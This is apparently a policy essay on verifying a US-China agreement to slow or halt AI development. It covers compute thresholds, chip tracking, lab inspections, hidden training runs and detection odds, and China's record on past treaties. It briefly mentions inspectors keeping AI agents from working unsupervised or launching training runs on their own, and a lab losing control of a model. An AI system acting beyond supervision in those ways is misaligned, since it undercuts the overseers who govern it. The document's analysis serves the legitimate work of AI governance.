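To enforce these limits, the two governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anything smaller poses little risk. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the threshold, starting with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, although an appendix to the paper allows up to two years for the smallest clusters.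 Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could also repeat some of the declared work to check the declared results. If they still couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

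Better algorithms would let the same chips produce more capable models, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, techniques for spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules.

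In his later paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most useful against secret projects, and automated code review to work best in known companies. He remains unsure how easily countries could verify restrictions on research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their agreement's drawbacks. It would mean forgoing useful AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and a risk of leaks of sensitive information. It would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, though they think an unrestrained race is more dangerous in this respect. The United States would also give up its lead, which many safety-concerned hawks would consider the greatest drawback. Scher and colleagues believe the design would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but acknowledge that the political will for it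 did not exist.

### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposed a simpler design in August. Choussat and Khoja, who both work at the Center for AI Safety, credit Dan Hendrycks with the premise. They want to slow AI development rather than halt it, and they think human inspectors could check a slowdown without new technology.

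American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies and data centres, where they could question staff and examine equipment. This goes further than having outside evaluators in AI companies, as Amodei wants, because the inspectors would represent a rival state. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already keep such records, so some of the work would be giving inspectors permission to read them.

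The inspectors would then look for forbidden work, using AI tools to help search the records. To limit automated research, they would examine the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were meant to make models more capable. They could limit how long AI agents worked without supervision and stop AI systems from starting training runs on their own. They could also restrict post-training, the later stage that gives a model particular skills, to safety work and narrow fields such as medicine.

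Inspectors at known companies would miss a project elsewhere, so the proposal adds chip accounting. The leading manufacturers would hand over detailed records of the chips they had made and sold. Inspectors would compare the total with the chips they could see, and a large shortfall would suggest a hidden project. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check.

A major advantage of whole-lab inspection is that it covers automated AI research, which is nearly invisible from outside. However, Choussat and Khoja report no trial of it. They compare it with inspections of banks and nuclear power plants, but those inspectors normally work for the government that has authority over the business. A Chinese laboratory might have its own government's help in deceiving American inspectors.

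### Methods that protect secrets

A less intrusive approach would let a company prove that it had followed a rule without revealing its code, its data or its customers' messages. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what a company might prove: that it used certain chips only to run models and not to train them, that it ran a particular model that had passed safety tests, or that a training run used the agreed code and data.

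*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one way to do the last of these. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data it used at each stage. An inspector later reruns a few segments of the training and checks that each leads from one snapshot to the next. The survey also covers schemes in which a large training run can start only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature.

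Such a proof covers only the work that the developer chose to record, so inspectors also need independent evidence of what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor that both trust. The fingerprints are only raw evidence, and other tools would still have to show that the work was correct and complied with the agreement.

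These tools are at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a frontier data centre. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the field's success.

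Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring secure enough to use against a state that cheats covertly. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress.

McGuire is therefore wrong if he means that no method exists. Human inspection is available now, but it exposes a lot of information, and methods that would expose little are probably years away.

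### How long a hidden training run would take

Suppose, for illustration, that a government conceals a cluster in which each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. It wants to complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ operations, 500 times the main limit in the draft agreement. The run would take about two years with 20,000 chips and about five months with 100,000.

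Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a government that waits before it starts.

| Hidden chips | Starting now | Starting after one year of progress | Starting after two years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
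| 20,000 | 2 years | 8 months | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 | 5 months | 7 weeks | 16 days |

A government with 20,000 hidden chips that waited a year before starting would finish in 20 months, including the wait, instead of 24. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would cut the two-year run to just over three months. A ban on research should slow these gains, but it is the hardest part of an agreement to check.

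Suppose too that inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 5% chance of discovering the site in any month. They would have a 71% chance of finding it during a two-year run but only a 23% chance during a five-month one. If a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter Beijing, only the five-month run is worth attempting. After a year of algorithmic progress, the chance of catching the 20,000-chip project falls to 34%, which is barely enough to deter it. The real odds would be worse, because a discovery in the last few weeks would leave little time to respond.

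The calculation covers only the training of a new model. A secret site could instead use existing models to do AI research, which might need far fewer chips. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem partly for this reason. At present most AI research needs human experts as well as compute, and those experts could reveal a secret project. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, such a project will need only the chips.

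### Undeclared sites

Both designs depend on finding the sites that a government doesn't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could detect most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless they have been deliberately hidden. Inspectors could recognise these sites by their cooling equipment, because a data centre of that size fits into a fairly small building but needs the kind of cooling plant that usually serves a much larger one. A data centre a tenth of that size can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. In one study of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones.

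Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tries to hide its sites, nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The run in the example above would take four years with 10,000 H100-equivalents and five months with 100,000. Verification would probably be adequate against the smaller project but might well fail against the larger one.

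Chip accounting makes compliance easier to verify, but it isn't enough on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Those chips appear in the manufacturers' records, but only under the first buyer's name. Choussat and Khoja are probably right that an audit could establish how many chips exist, but inspectors would also have to find them.

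Inspections may get easier over time. AI chips usually work for only a few years, so a hidden stock loses its value if no one can add new chips to it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new production were controlled, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

People working on a secret project could also expose it. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial misconduct. Nobody knows how many Chinese engineers would accept, given the risk to themselves and their relatives.

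The estimates are uncertain. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether detection is technically feasible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what either would do after finding a violation.

### Leaked trade secrets

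Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory would see its code, methods and plans. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because employees move between companies, staff share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. Scher also thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

Even so, reading all of the secrets as they appear would give China more than stealing some of them after a delay. While American companies are ahead, China would also learn more from its inspections than it revealed. A limit on training would restrict what Chinese laboratories could do with the knowledge while the agreement lasted, but they would still have it afterwards.

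How much whole-lab inspection would reduce the American lead depends on what the lead consists of. If it is mainly an advantage in chips, as Anthropic argues, a Chinese company that knew all the American methods would still lack the hardware to make full use of them. If the lead is mainly in methods, inspection would give much of it away.

The draft agreement includes rules meant to limit what inspectors could leak. They would read code and data under supervision, the system would log what they opened, and they could not take storage devices out of the building, but they would still remember what they had read.

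The draft also allows lighter checks, with less access for foreigners, at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Neither government would be likely to sign without such an exception. But a military site is an obvious place for a secret project, so the exception makes cheating easier.

### Refused access

Under the draft agreement, a country that suspected a site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. China would have a seat on the Council, so it could veto an inspection of its own territory, as the United States could. The host could also reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

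Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Scher notes, however, that no state has ever demanded one under the convention.

If a country refused, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and on threats. The draft allows sanctions, sabotage of AI projects and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Choussat and Khoja suggest tighter export controls, pressure on chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Some of these measures could start the kind of conflict that both camps hope to avoid, and a government might hesitate to use them on suspicion alone.

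If a country expelled inspectors from a declared site, others would at least know immediately, but a breakout could follow quickly. At the rate in the example, a country that used a million declared chips for training would complete the run in about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which could make a breakout take a decade or more, but judged the loss of useful services too great. They also mention letting each country permanently disable the other's chips remotely. This would allow an almost instant response, but either government could also shut down much of the other's AI industry without cause.

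### The nuclear comparison

Choussat and Khoja point out that for more than two decades American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. They argue that if this was possible in Siberia and North Dakota, inspectors can read work logs in Shenzhen and Silicon Valley. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

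This is good evidence that rivals will accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. In some respects AI should be easier to monitor than warheads, which can sit unnoticed in a bunker, because a data centre has to draw power and get rid of heat whenever it is in use.

START I allowed each side 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads, so inspectors could have missed a few hidden ones with little effect on the balance. If hawks are right that one AI project could be decisive, an AI agreement could fail because inspectors missed a single project.

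Inspecting whole AI laboratories would require each side to reveal more about its technology than the Cold War nuclear treaties did. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could stand outside certain factories and weigh or x-ray departing vehicles, but they could not go inside. Counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to build them, whereas reading a laboratory's code may teach them exactly how to build its models.

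Routine inspection did not uncover every nuclear programme either. In Iran and North Korea, intelligence from member states helped the agency investigate undeclared activities. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, even though other countries had warning. Scher thinks secret AI research would be even harder to find, because only chips and data centres leave a noticeable physical trace and research needs relatively few chips.

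The 1963 test ban, another nuclear treaty, excluded underground explosions because they were difficult to detect. A more modest AI agreement could similarly cover only very large training runs and work inside known laboratories, leaving out small-scale research. But unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a given AI model has been falling by two-thirds a year as algorithms improve. If that continued, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which satellites can no longer reliably detect it.

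## What China's record on past agreements shows

Inspectors would probably miss some hidden projects, so an AI agreement would depend partly on whether Beijing meant to keep it. Hawks judge this by China's conduct under earlier agreements. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. China has broken earlier international commitments.
2. An agreement on AI would resemble those commitments.
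3. Therefore China would break it.

McGuire writes that China's record of abiding by arms control commitments "is poor", though he names no particular breach. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, take their examples from reactor technology, COVID-19, climate policy and sanctions on North Korea. They expect Beijing to sign AI agreements that hold American companies back and then break them, "probably flagrantly".

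The first premise is true, as it would be of most large countries. The second is harder to assess, because China has made many kinds of promises and anyone can pick the ones that support their case. A promise is better evidence of how China would treat an AI agreement if keeping it meant giving something up and if others could check whether China kept it.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

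In the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, news reports suggested that the Obama administration was ready to impose sanctions over the hacking of American companies. Beijing sent one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate, as Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage.

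The 2015 US-China agreement on hacking was a political commitment, not a treaty. It set up twice-yearly meetings of ministers and a hotline for complaints, but only intelligence agencies and private security companies could tell who was hacking whom. Obama told reporters the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

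At first, China seemed to be keeping its word on economic cyber-espionage. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought so. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The number of networks they broke into fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

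But the pledge may not have caused the decline. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and American indictments and threats of sanctions. FireEye also found that 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge.

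By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking the agreement. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* describes a 215-page government report that found multiple violations but gave no specifics. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters.

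Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. The first is that Beijing never meant to stop its espionage, which it was already moving from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. The pledge gave it a successful summit in return for a change it would have made anyway. The second is that Beijing complied until the Trump administration's tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. A Lawfare commentary on FireEye's findings is closer to the first view. It describes the episode as cooperation more than coercion, because American exposure of rogue hackers helped Xi bring his forces under control.

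On either account, Beijing kept an unverified promise only while it suited its interests. Hawks can also draw a warning from the pledge's wording. Segal and Laskai note that the pledge might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, because a government could claim a security motive. Advanced AI has both kinds of use, so a Chinese agency that stole an American model could make the same claim.

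### The Spratly Islands

At the same press conference, Xi spoke about the Spratly Islands, disputed reefs in the South China Sea where China was building artificial islands. He said the work did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". There was no signed text on the subject and no agreed definition of militarization. RUSI's *Defining Militarisation*, a commentary from a British defence institute, points out that observers had to guess what China meant by the word, and that several countries kept military facilities in the area.

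Within weeks the Foreign Ministry defined militarisation narrowly. Its spokeswoman acknowledged "a limited amount of necessary military facilities" but denied that they amounted to militarisation, as The Diplomat's *China Won’t ‘Militarize’ the South China Sea* (2015) reported.

In December 2016, satellite images showed what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns and short-range defences against missiles on seven reefs. The Diplomat's *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016) argued that China had broken no promise, because Chinese officials had reserved the right to build defences months before Xi spoke, and because "does not intend" is weaker than "will not". The article also suggested that Beijing counted weapons as defensive if, like these, they could not project power over long distances.

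The weapons China went on to deploy failed that test. The Diplomat's *China Deploys Long-Range Anti-Ship and Anti-Air Missiles to Spratly Islands* (2018) put the range of the new anti-ship missiles at 160 to 250 nautical miles, enough to threaten ships in most of the southern half of the South China Sea. The article called the bases "unambiguously" militarised, although it too said that people had often mistaken Xi's statement for a pledge. In 2020 the State Department accused Xi of breaking a promise, according to The Washington Times (2020).

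Xi's assurance that the construction would affect nobody proved false. Whether he broke a promise about militarisation is less clear, since he had only stated an intention. For an AI agreement, it matters more that other governments had no agreed way to respond, even though satellites revealed each step.

### Hong Kong

The Sino-British Joint Declaration is a stronger case for hawks because it is a treaty. Britain and China signed it in 1984 and registered it with the United Nations. China promised that for 50 years after the 1997 handover, Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy, its own courts and legal system, and freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The British government reports to Parliament on Hong Kong every six months, but the treaty provides no tribunal to rule on violations and no penalty for them.

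In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the territory's legislature. The next year it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90, and the British government said China was in a state of ongoing non-compliance with the Sino-British Joint Declaration.

Beijing replies that Hong Kong is an internal matter, that the law restored order after the violent protests of 2019, and that China alone can interpret the policies it set out in the declaration. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. That position is hard to reconcile with a registered treaty that still had 30 years to run.

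China kept to most of its agreement on Hong Kong for two decades, but over that time it had less and less to lose by breaking it. Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3% by 2020. An AI treaty meant to last for decades could weaken in the same way. China now needs foreign chips, so losing access to them would be a serious penalty, but it would matter much less once Chinese factories could make equivalent ones.

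### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 China agreed to increase its purchases of American goods and services above 2017 levels by a total of $200 billion over two years. The promise was binding and exact, and anyone could use trade statistics to check whether China kept it. If talks over a breach failed, the injured side could impose tariffs, and the other side could only accept them or leave the agreement.

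China bought less than 60% of the promised total. The economist Chad Bown, who tracked the purchases month by month, calculated that China bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic cut travel and trade, and safety regulators had grounded Boeing's best-selling aircraft. Bown also thought the targets were unrealistic from the start.

A government that signs a target it can't expect to meet is not a reliable partner. But the shortfall showed up at once in trade statistics, so the breach wasn't secret. The promise also required China to bring about an outcome that depended on thousands of buyers, whereas a limit on AI training runs would require it to stop companies from doing something, which the Chinese state does more easily.

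### Nuclear tests and arms control

McGuire may have in mind China's export promises of the 1990s. In 1992 China told Washington that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement that restricts missile sales. The next year the United States concluded that China was supplying missile parts to Pakistan and imposed sanctions. China denied violating the guidelines.

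A halt to nuclear testing is a closer parallel to a limit on AI development, since a country that stops testing gives up a way of improving its weapons. When China announced a halt in July 1996, it had carried out only 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand. China then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, and so accepted a limit that left it permanently behind in test experience. But it had kept testing during the negotiations and stopped only after finishing its final series.

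The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Its organisation still runs a worldwide network of sensors that can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Nobody has shown that China has carried out a nuclear test that large since 1996.

Smaller tests are in dispute. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffling the shock. China denied it. The head of the treaty organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but this does not rule out a small one. If the accusation is true, China kept its promise only where others could check.

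China has refused to negotiate limits on the size of its nuclear arsenal, which is much smaller than America's. In 2024 it also suspended arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. These refusals suggest that Beijing would be slow to sign an AI agreement, but they are not broken promises.

McGuire attributes the reluctance partly to Chinese military thinking. He reports that leading People's Liberation Army strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese officials use the word "struggle" for many things, including campaigns against poverty, so the word alone proves little. The strategists' view of the Soviet decline is more revealing because it gives them a reason to refuse limits or seek favourable ones, and might also lead them to excuse cheating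 on unfavourable ones.

McGuire adds that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. McGuire overlooks 1969, when fighting on the Soviet border led Chinese leaders to fear a nuclear attack and leave Beijing. But they responded by seeking better relations with Washington, not by negotiating limits on weapons.

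### Reactors, COVID-19, climate and North Korea

Some of De la Bruyère and Picarsic's examples are more useful than others. In 2006 China chose a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse for its nuclear power programme. They write that hackers and others with ties to the Chinese government stole the company's designs and data over the following decade, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with some of this theft in 2014. The case is a serious warning for anyone proposing a joint laboratory, but it is weaker evidence of whether China would observe a limit on its own projects.

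They write that COVID-19 probably came from a Chinese laboratory that had received American money, a claim on which intelligence agencies are divided. Their other charge, that Beijing withheld vital information in the first weeks, is better supported. The Associated Press found that officials held back the virus's genetic sequence for more than a week after government laboratories had decoded it. The International Health Regulations, which bind China, require governments to report such outbreaks promptly, but they provide no way to inspect or punish a country that doesn't.

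The early COVID-19 outbreak is the most relevant precedent for a channel to report AI incidents. Local officials in Wuhan feared blame, and their superiors feared embarrassment abroad. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, officials would have the same reasons to delay reporting it.

The climate example is weaker. De la Bruyère and Picarsic contrast China's pledges with its record construction of coal plants. But China had promised that its emissions would peak before 2030, not that it would stop building coal plants. According to its own figures, it also met its target for 2020 on carbon emissions per unit of economic output.

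China voted for the United Nations sanctions on North Korea and says it enforces them. In 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and others asked China to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea, but it did not. The sanctions are binding, but enforcing them in full could destabilise a neighbour Beijing wants to preserve.

### Agreements that China has mostly kept

Cooperation advocates can point to China's record on nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections to check that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons. China doesn't have to accept these inspections because it is a recognised nuclear power, but it has offered some civilian sites since the late 1980s. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring a stronger inspection agreement into force. The agency has regularly concluded that the material it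 checked remained in peaceful use.

These inspections are a small burden on China, because its weapons sites are exempt and it chooses which facilities to offer. China has been less reliable about a related promise that nobody checks. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed to publish their stocks of civilian plutonium every year, but China stopped after reporting its figures for 2016.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows much wider inspection. China ratified it in 1997, declared former production sites and has since received hundreds of inspections, none of which led to a finding that it keeps a chemical arsenal. The State Department still says it can't certify China's compliance, because of research at military institutes on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons. Giving up chemical weapons was easy for China because they were of little value to it when it already had nuclear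 weapons.

China breached the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and then corrected the breach. The treaty required developing countries to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from an environmental group found foam makers who admitted using the gas.

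Beijing sent inspectors to factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. Nothing suggests that the central government had ordered the cheating. Companies cheated to save money, and local officials either missed it or ignored it. In the same two provinces, officials had under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

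So a Chinese breach of an AI agreement might begin with a company and a friendly city government, and Beijing might want to stop it once someone found out. Hawks can reply that the source took about six years to become public, and a secret AI project could finish in far less time. Beijing also had no interest in protecting makers of cheap foam, but it might well protect a laboratory close to a breakthrough.

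At the World Trade Organization, judges rather than inspectors decide whether a country has broken the rules. China joined in 2001 and has lost many cases since. It has usually changed the law or policy at issue, though often late and by no more than the ruling required. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. They won in 2014, and China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015.

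China lost a case about bank cards in 2012, but no American card company could process domestic payments in Chinese currency until 2020. The legal scholar Timothy Webster calls this pattern "paper compliance". A country that loses a case faces no penalty for the years before the ruling, so breaking the rules for a while can be worthwhile.

### What separates kept promises from broken ones

The table compares the main cases by how exact the promise was, who could check it, and what it cost China to keep.

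| Promise | Exact terms? | Who could check | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking | Partly | Security companies and intelligence agencies | High | Attacks fell, then breaches by 2018, according to Washington |
| No intention to militarise the Spratlys | No | Anyone with satellite images | High | Long-range missiles in 2018 |
| Hong Kong's autonomy | Partly | Anyone, but no court could rule | High after 2019 | Kept in large part, then broken |
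| Phase One purchases | Yes | Anyone with trade statistics | High | Missed by more than 40% |
| No nuclear tests | Yes | A sensor network, except for small tests | Moderate | No proven breach |
| Nuclear safeguards | Yes | Inspectors at selected sites | Low | Kept |
| No chemical weapons | Yes | Inspectors | Low | No arsenal found; doubts about research |
| No CFC-11 | Yes | Scientists in other countries | Low for Beijing | Companies cheated; Beijing stopped them |
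| Trade rulings | Yes | Judges and trading partners | Varied | Mostly obeyed, often late and narrowly |

China has kept specific promises better than vague ones, and inspected promises better than uninspected ones. But the inspected promises were also easy for China to keep. Governments accept inspectors most readily where they have little to hide, so these cases can't show whether China kept those promises because of inspection or because doing so was easy.

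Detection alone did not produce compliance. Everyone could see the missiles on the reefs, the security law and the missing purchases. Other governments protested, but none imposed a penalty large enough to change Beijing's mind. In the hacking case, the threat of sanctions led Beijing to negotiate, though FireEye's dates leave it uncertain how much the resulting pledge changed China's behavior.

The test ban is the best guide to a limit on AI, because it restrained a technology that mattered to China's security. It supports some optimism that China would comply with limits on large, visible activities, but very little about small, hidden ones. But nuclear testing offered China better weapons, not the chance to overtake every rival at once. China has never accepted an inspected limit on a technology that it expected to be decisive, so there is no example of it keeping or breaking one.

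### Beijing's distrust of Washington

Chinese officials have their own complaints about the United States' record on agreements. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, in 2020. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

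Most of these withdrawals were lawful, because the treaties allowed members to leave after giving notice. Before the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it had accused Russia, with good evidence, of cheating. A country that leaves openly gives the others time to react, unlike one that stays in and cheats. But a Chinese planner deciding whether to give up years of AI development would worry about both withdrawal and cheating, because either could leave China behind.

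Beijing's oldest complaint resembles the American one about the Spratlys. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States stated that it "intends to reduce gradually" its arms sales to Taiwan, but it is still selling arms there more than four decades later. American officials answer that the statement depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement and that it created no legal obligation. That position leaves the United States with a weak claim that Xi's statement about the Spratlys was a binding pledge.

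American conduct may affect whether China complies with agreements as well as whether it signs them. If Beijing expects the next president to abandon an agreement, it has less to gain from complying and more reason to prepare in secret. Segal and Laskai's second explanation for the return of hacking is similar, although the provocation was a trade war rather than a broken pledge. But China continued to accept nuclear and chemical inspections while Washington was leaving other agreements, so American withdrawals don't automatically lead to Chinese ones. Distrust of Washington also can't explain China's treatment of Hong Kong, because that agreement was with Britain.

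### How much trust an agreement would need

The record doesn't give a probability that China would comply, but we can compare it with the thresholds in the earlier worked example. With an expected loss of 2 from racing and no means of detection, the United States needs to be at least 50% confident that China will show restraint. The hawks are right that China's unverified promises don't justify that much confidence when keeping them requires a significant sacrifice. This is a strong argument against any halt or slowdown without verification.

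If there is an even chance of detecting a violation in time, an agreement is worth making even if the chance that China will keep it is only one in six. China's conduct under the test ban, the Montreal Protocol and the trade rulings makes it hard to conclude that the chance is lower than that. Someone who rejects every agreement because China can't be trusted must therefore also argue either that AI is so valuable that the earlier cases don't apply or that timely detection is much less likely than even.

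Both arguments are reasonable when applied to a ban on superintelligence. They are weaker when applied to a limit on very large training runs at known sites, especially if the agreement defines violations numerically and each side can respond to a breach without the other's consent.

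## Whether an American slowdown would let China catch up

Hawks also worry that the United States could lose its lead by slowing down, even if China never broke a promise. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has said that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. On this view, each month of slowdown shortens the lead by a month, because China would not slow down in return.

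Amodei accepts much of this reasoning even though he wants the industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Other critics think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He points out that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. But the download figures don't show that a slowdown would let China catch up, because Chinese models could spread across the world while staying months behind the best American ones.

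There is better evidence that China would not slow down voluntarily. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, says on the podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

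### Acting alone or by agreement

If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese companies could keep using all their chips and researchers openly. The American lead would shrink unless something else held them back.

If both countries agreed to slow down and China complied, the result would depend on the type of limit. A limit on speed would preserve the gap in capability, but the gap would take longer to close. If both countries moved at half their present speed, a gap that takes seven months to close today would take 14. Under a ceiling on capability, Chinese laboratories would keep improving until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty works largely like a ceiling, so the United States would lose its lead under it.

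If China broke the agreement, American laboratories would hold back until Washington found out. But a secret project could use only hidden chips and trusted staff, so it would probably advance more slowly than China's whole AI industry working in the open. If Washington discovered the cheating after three months, the United States would have lost at most three months of progress, plus the time needed to restart.

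Many safety rules would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025, argued that the burden of such rules was too small to matter beside a tenfold American advantage in compute. That may be true of testing and reporting requirements, but Amodei and others have since proposed slowdowns that could delay development by months.

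### How long the lead is

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data include models released as late as December 2025.

Later estimates are similar. McGuire puts the lag at eight months, as does the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in an August 2026 report. In October, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article published by Hindustan Times, gave three to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two open-weight models, but its estimate covers only cyber tasks.

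Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long China will take to reach today's American level. The second measure is the one that matters for a slowdown, but it is a forecast that depends on how many chips Chinese companies will have and how they will use them.

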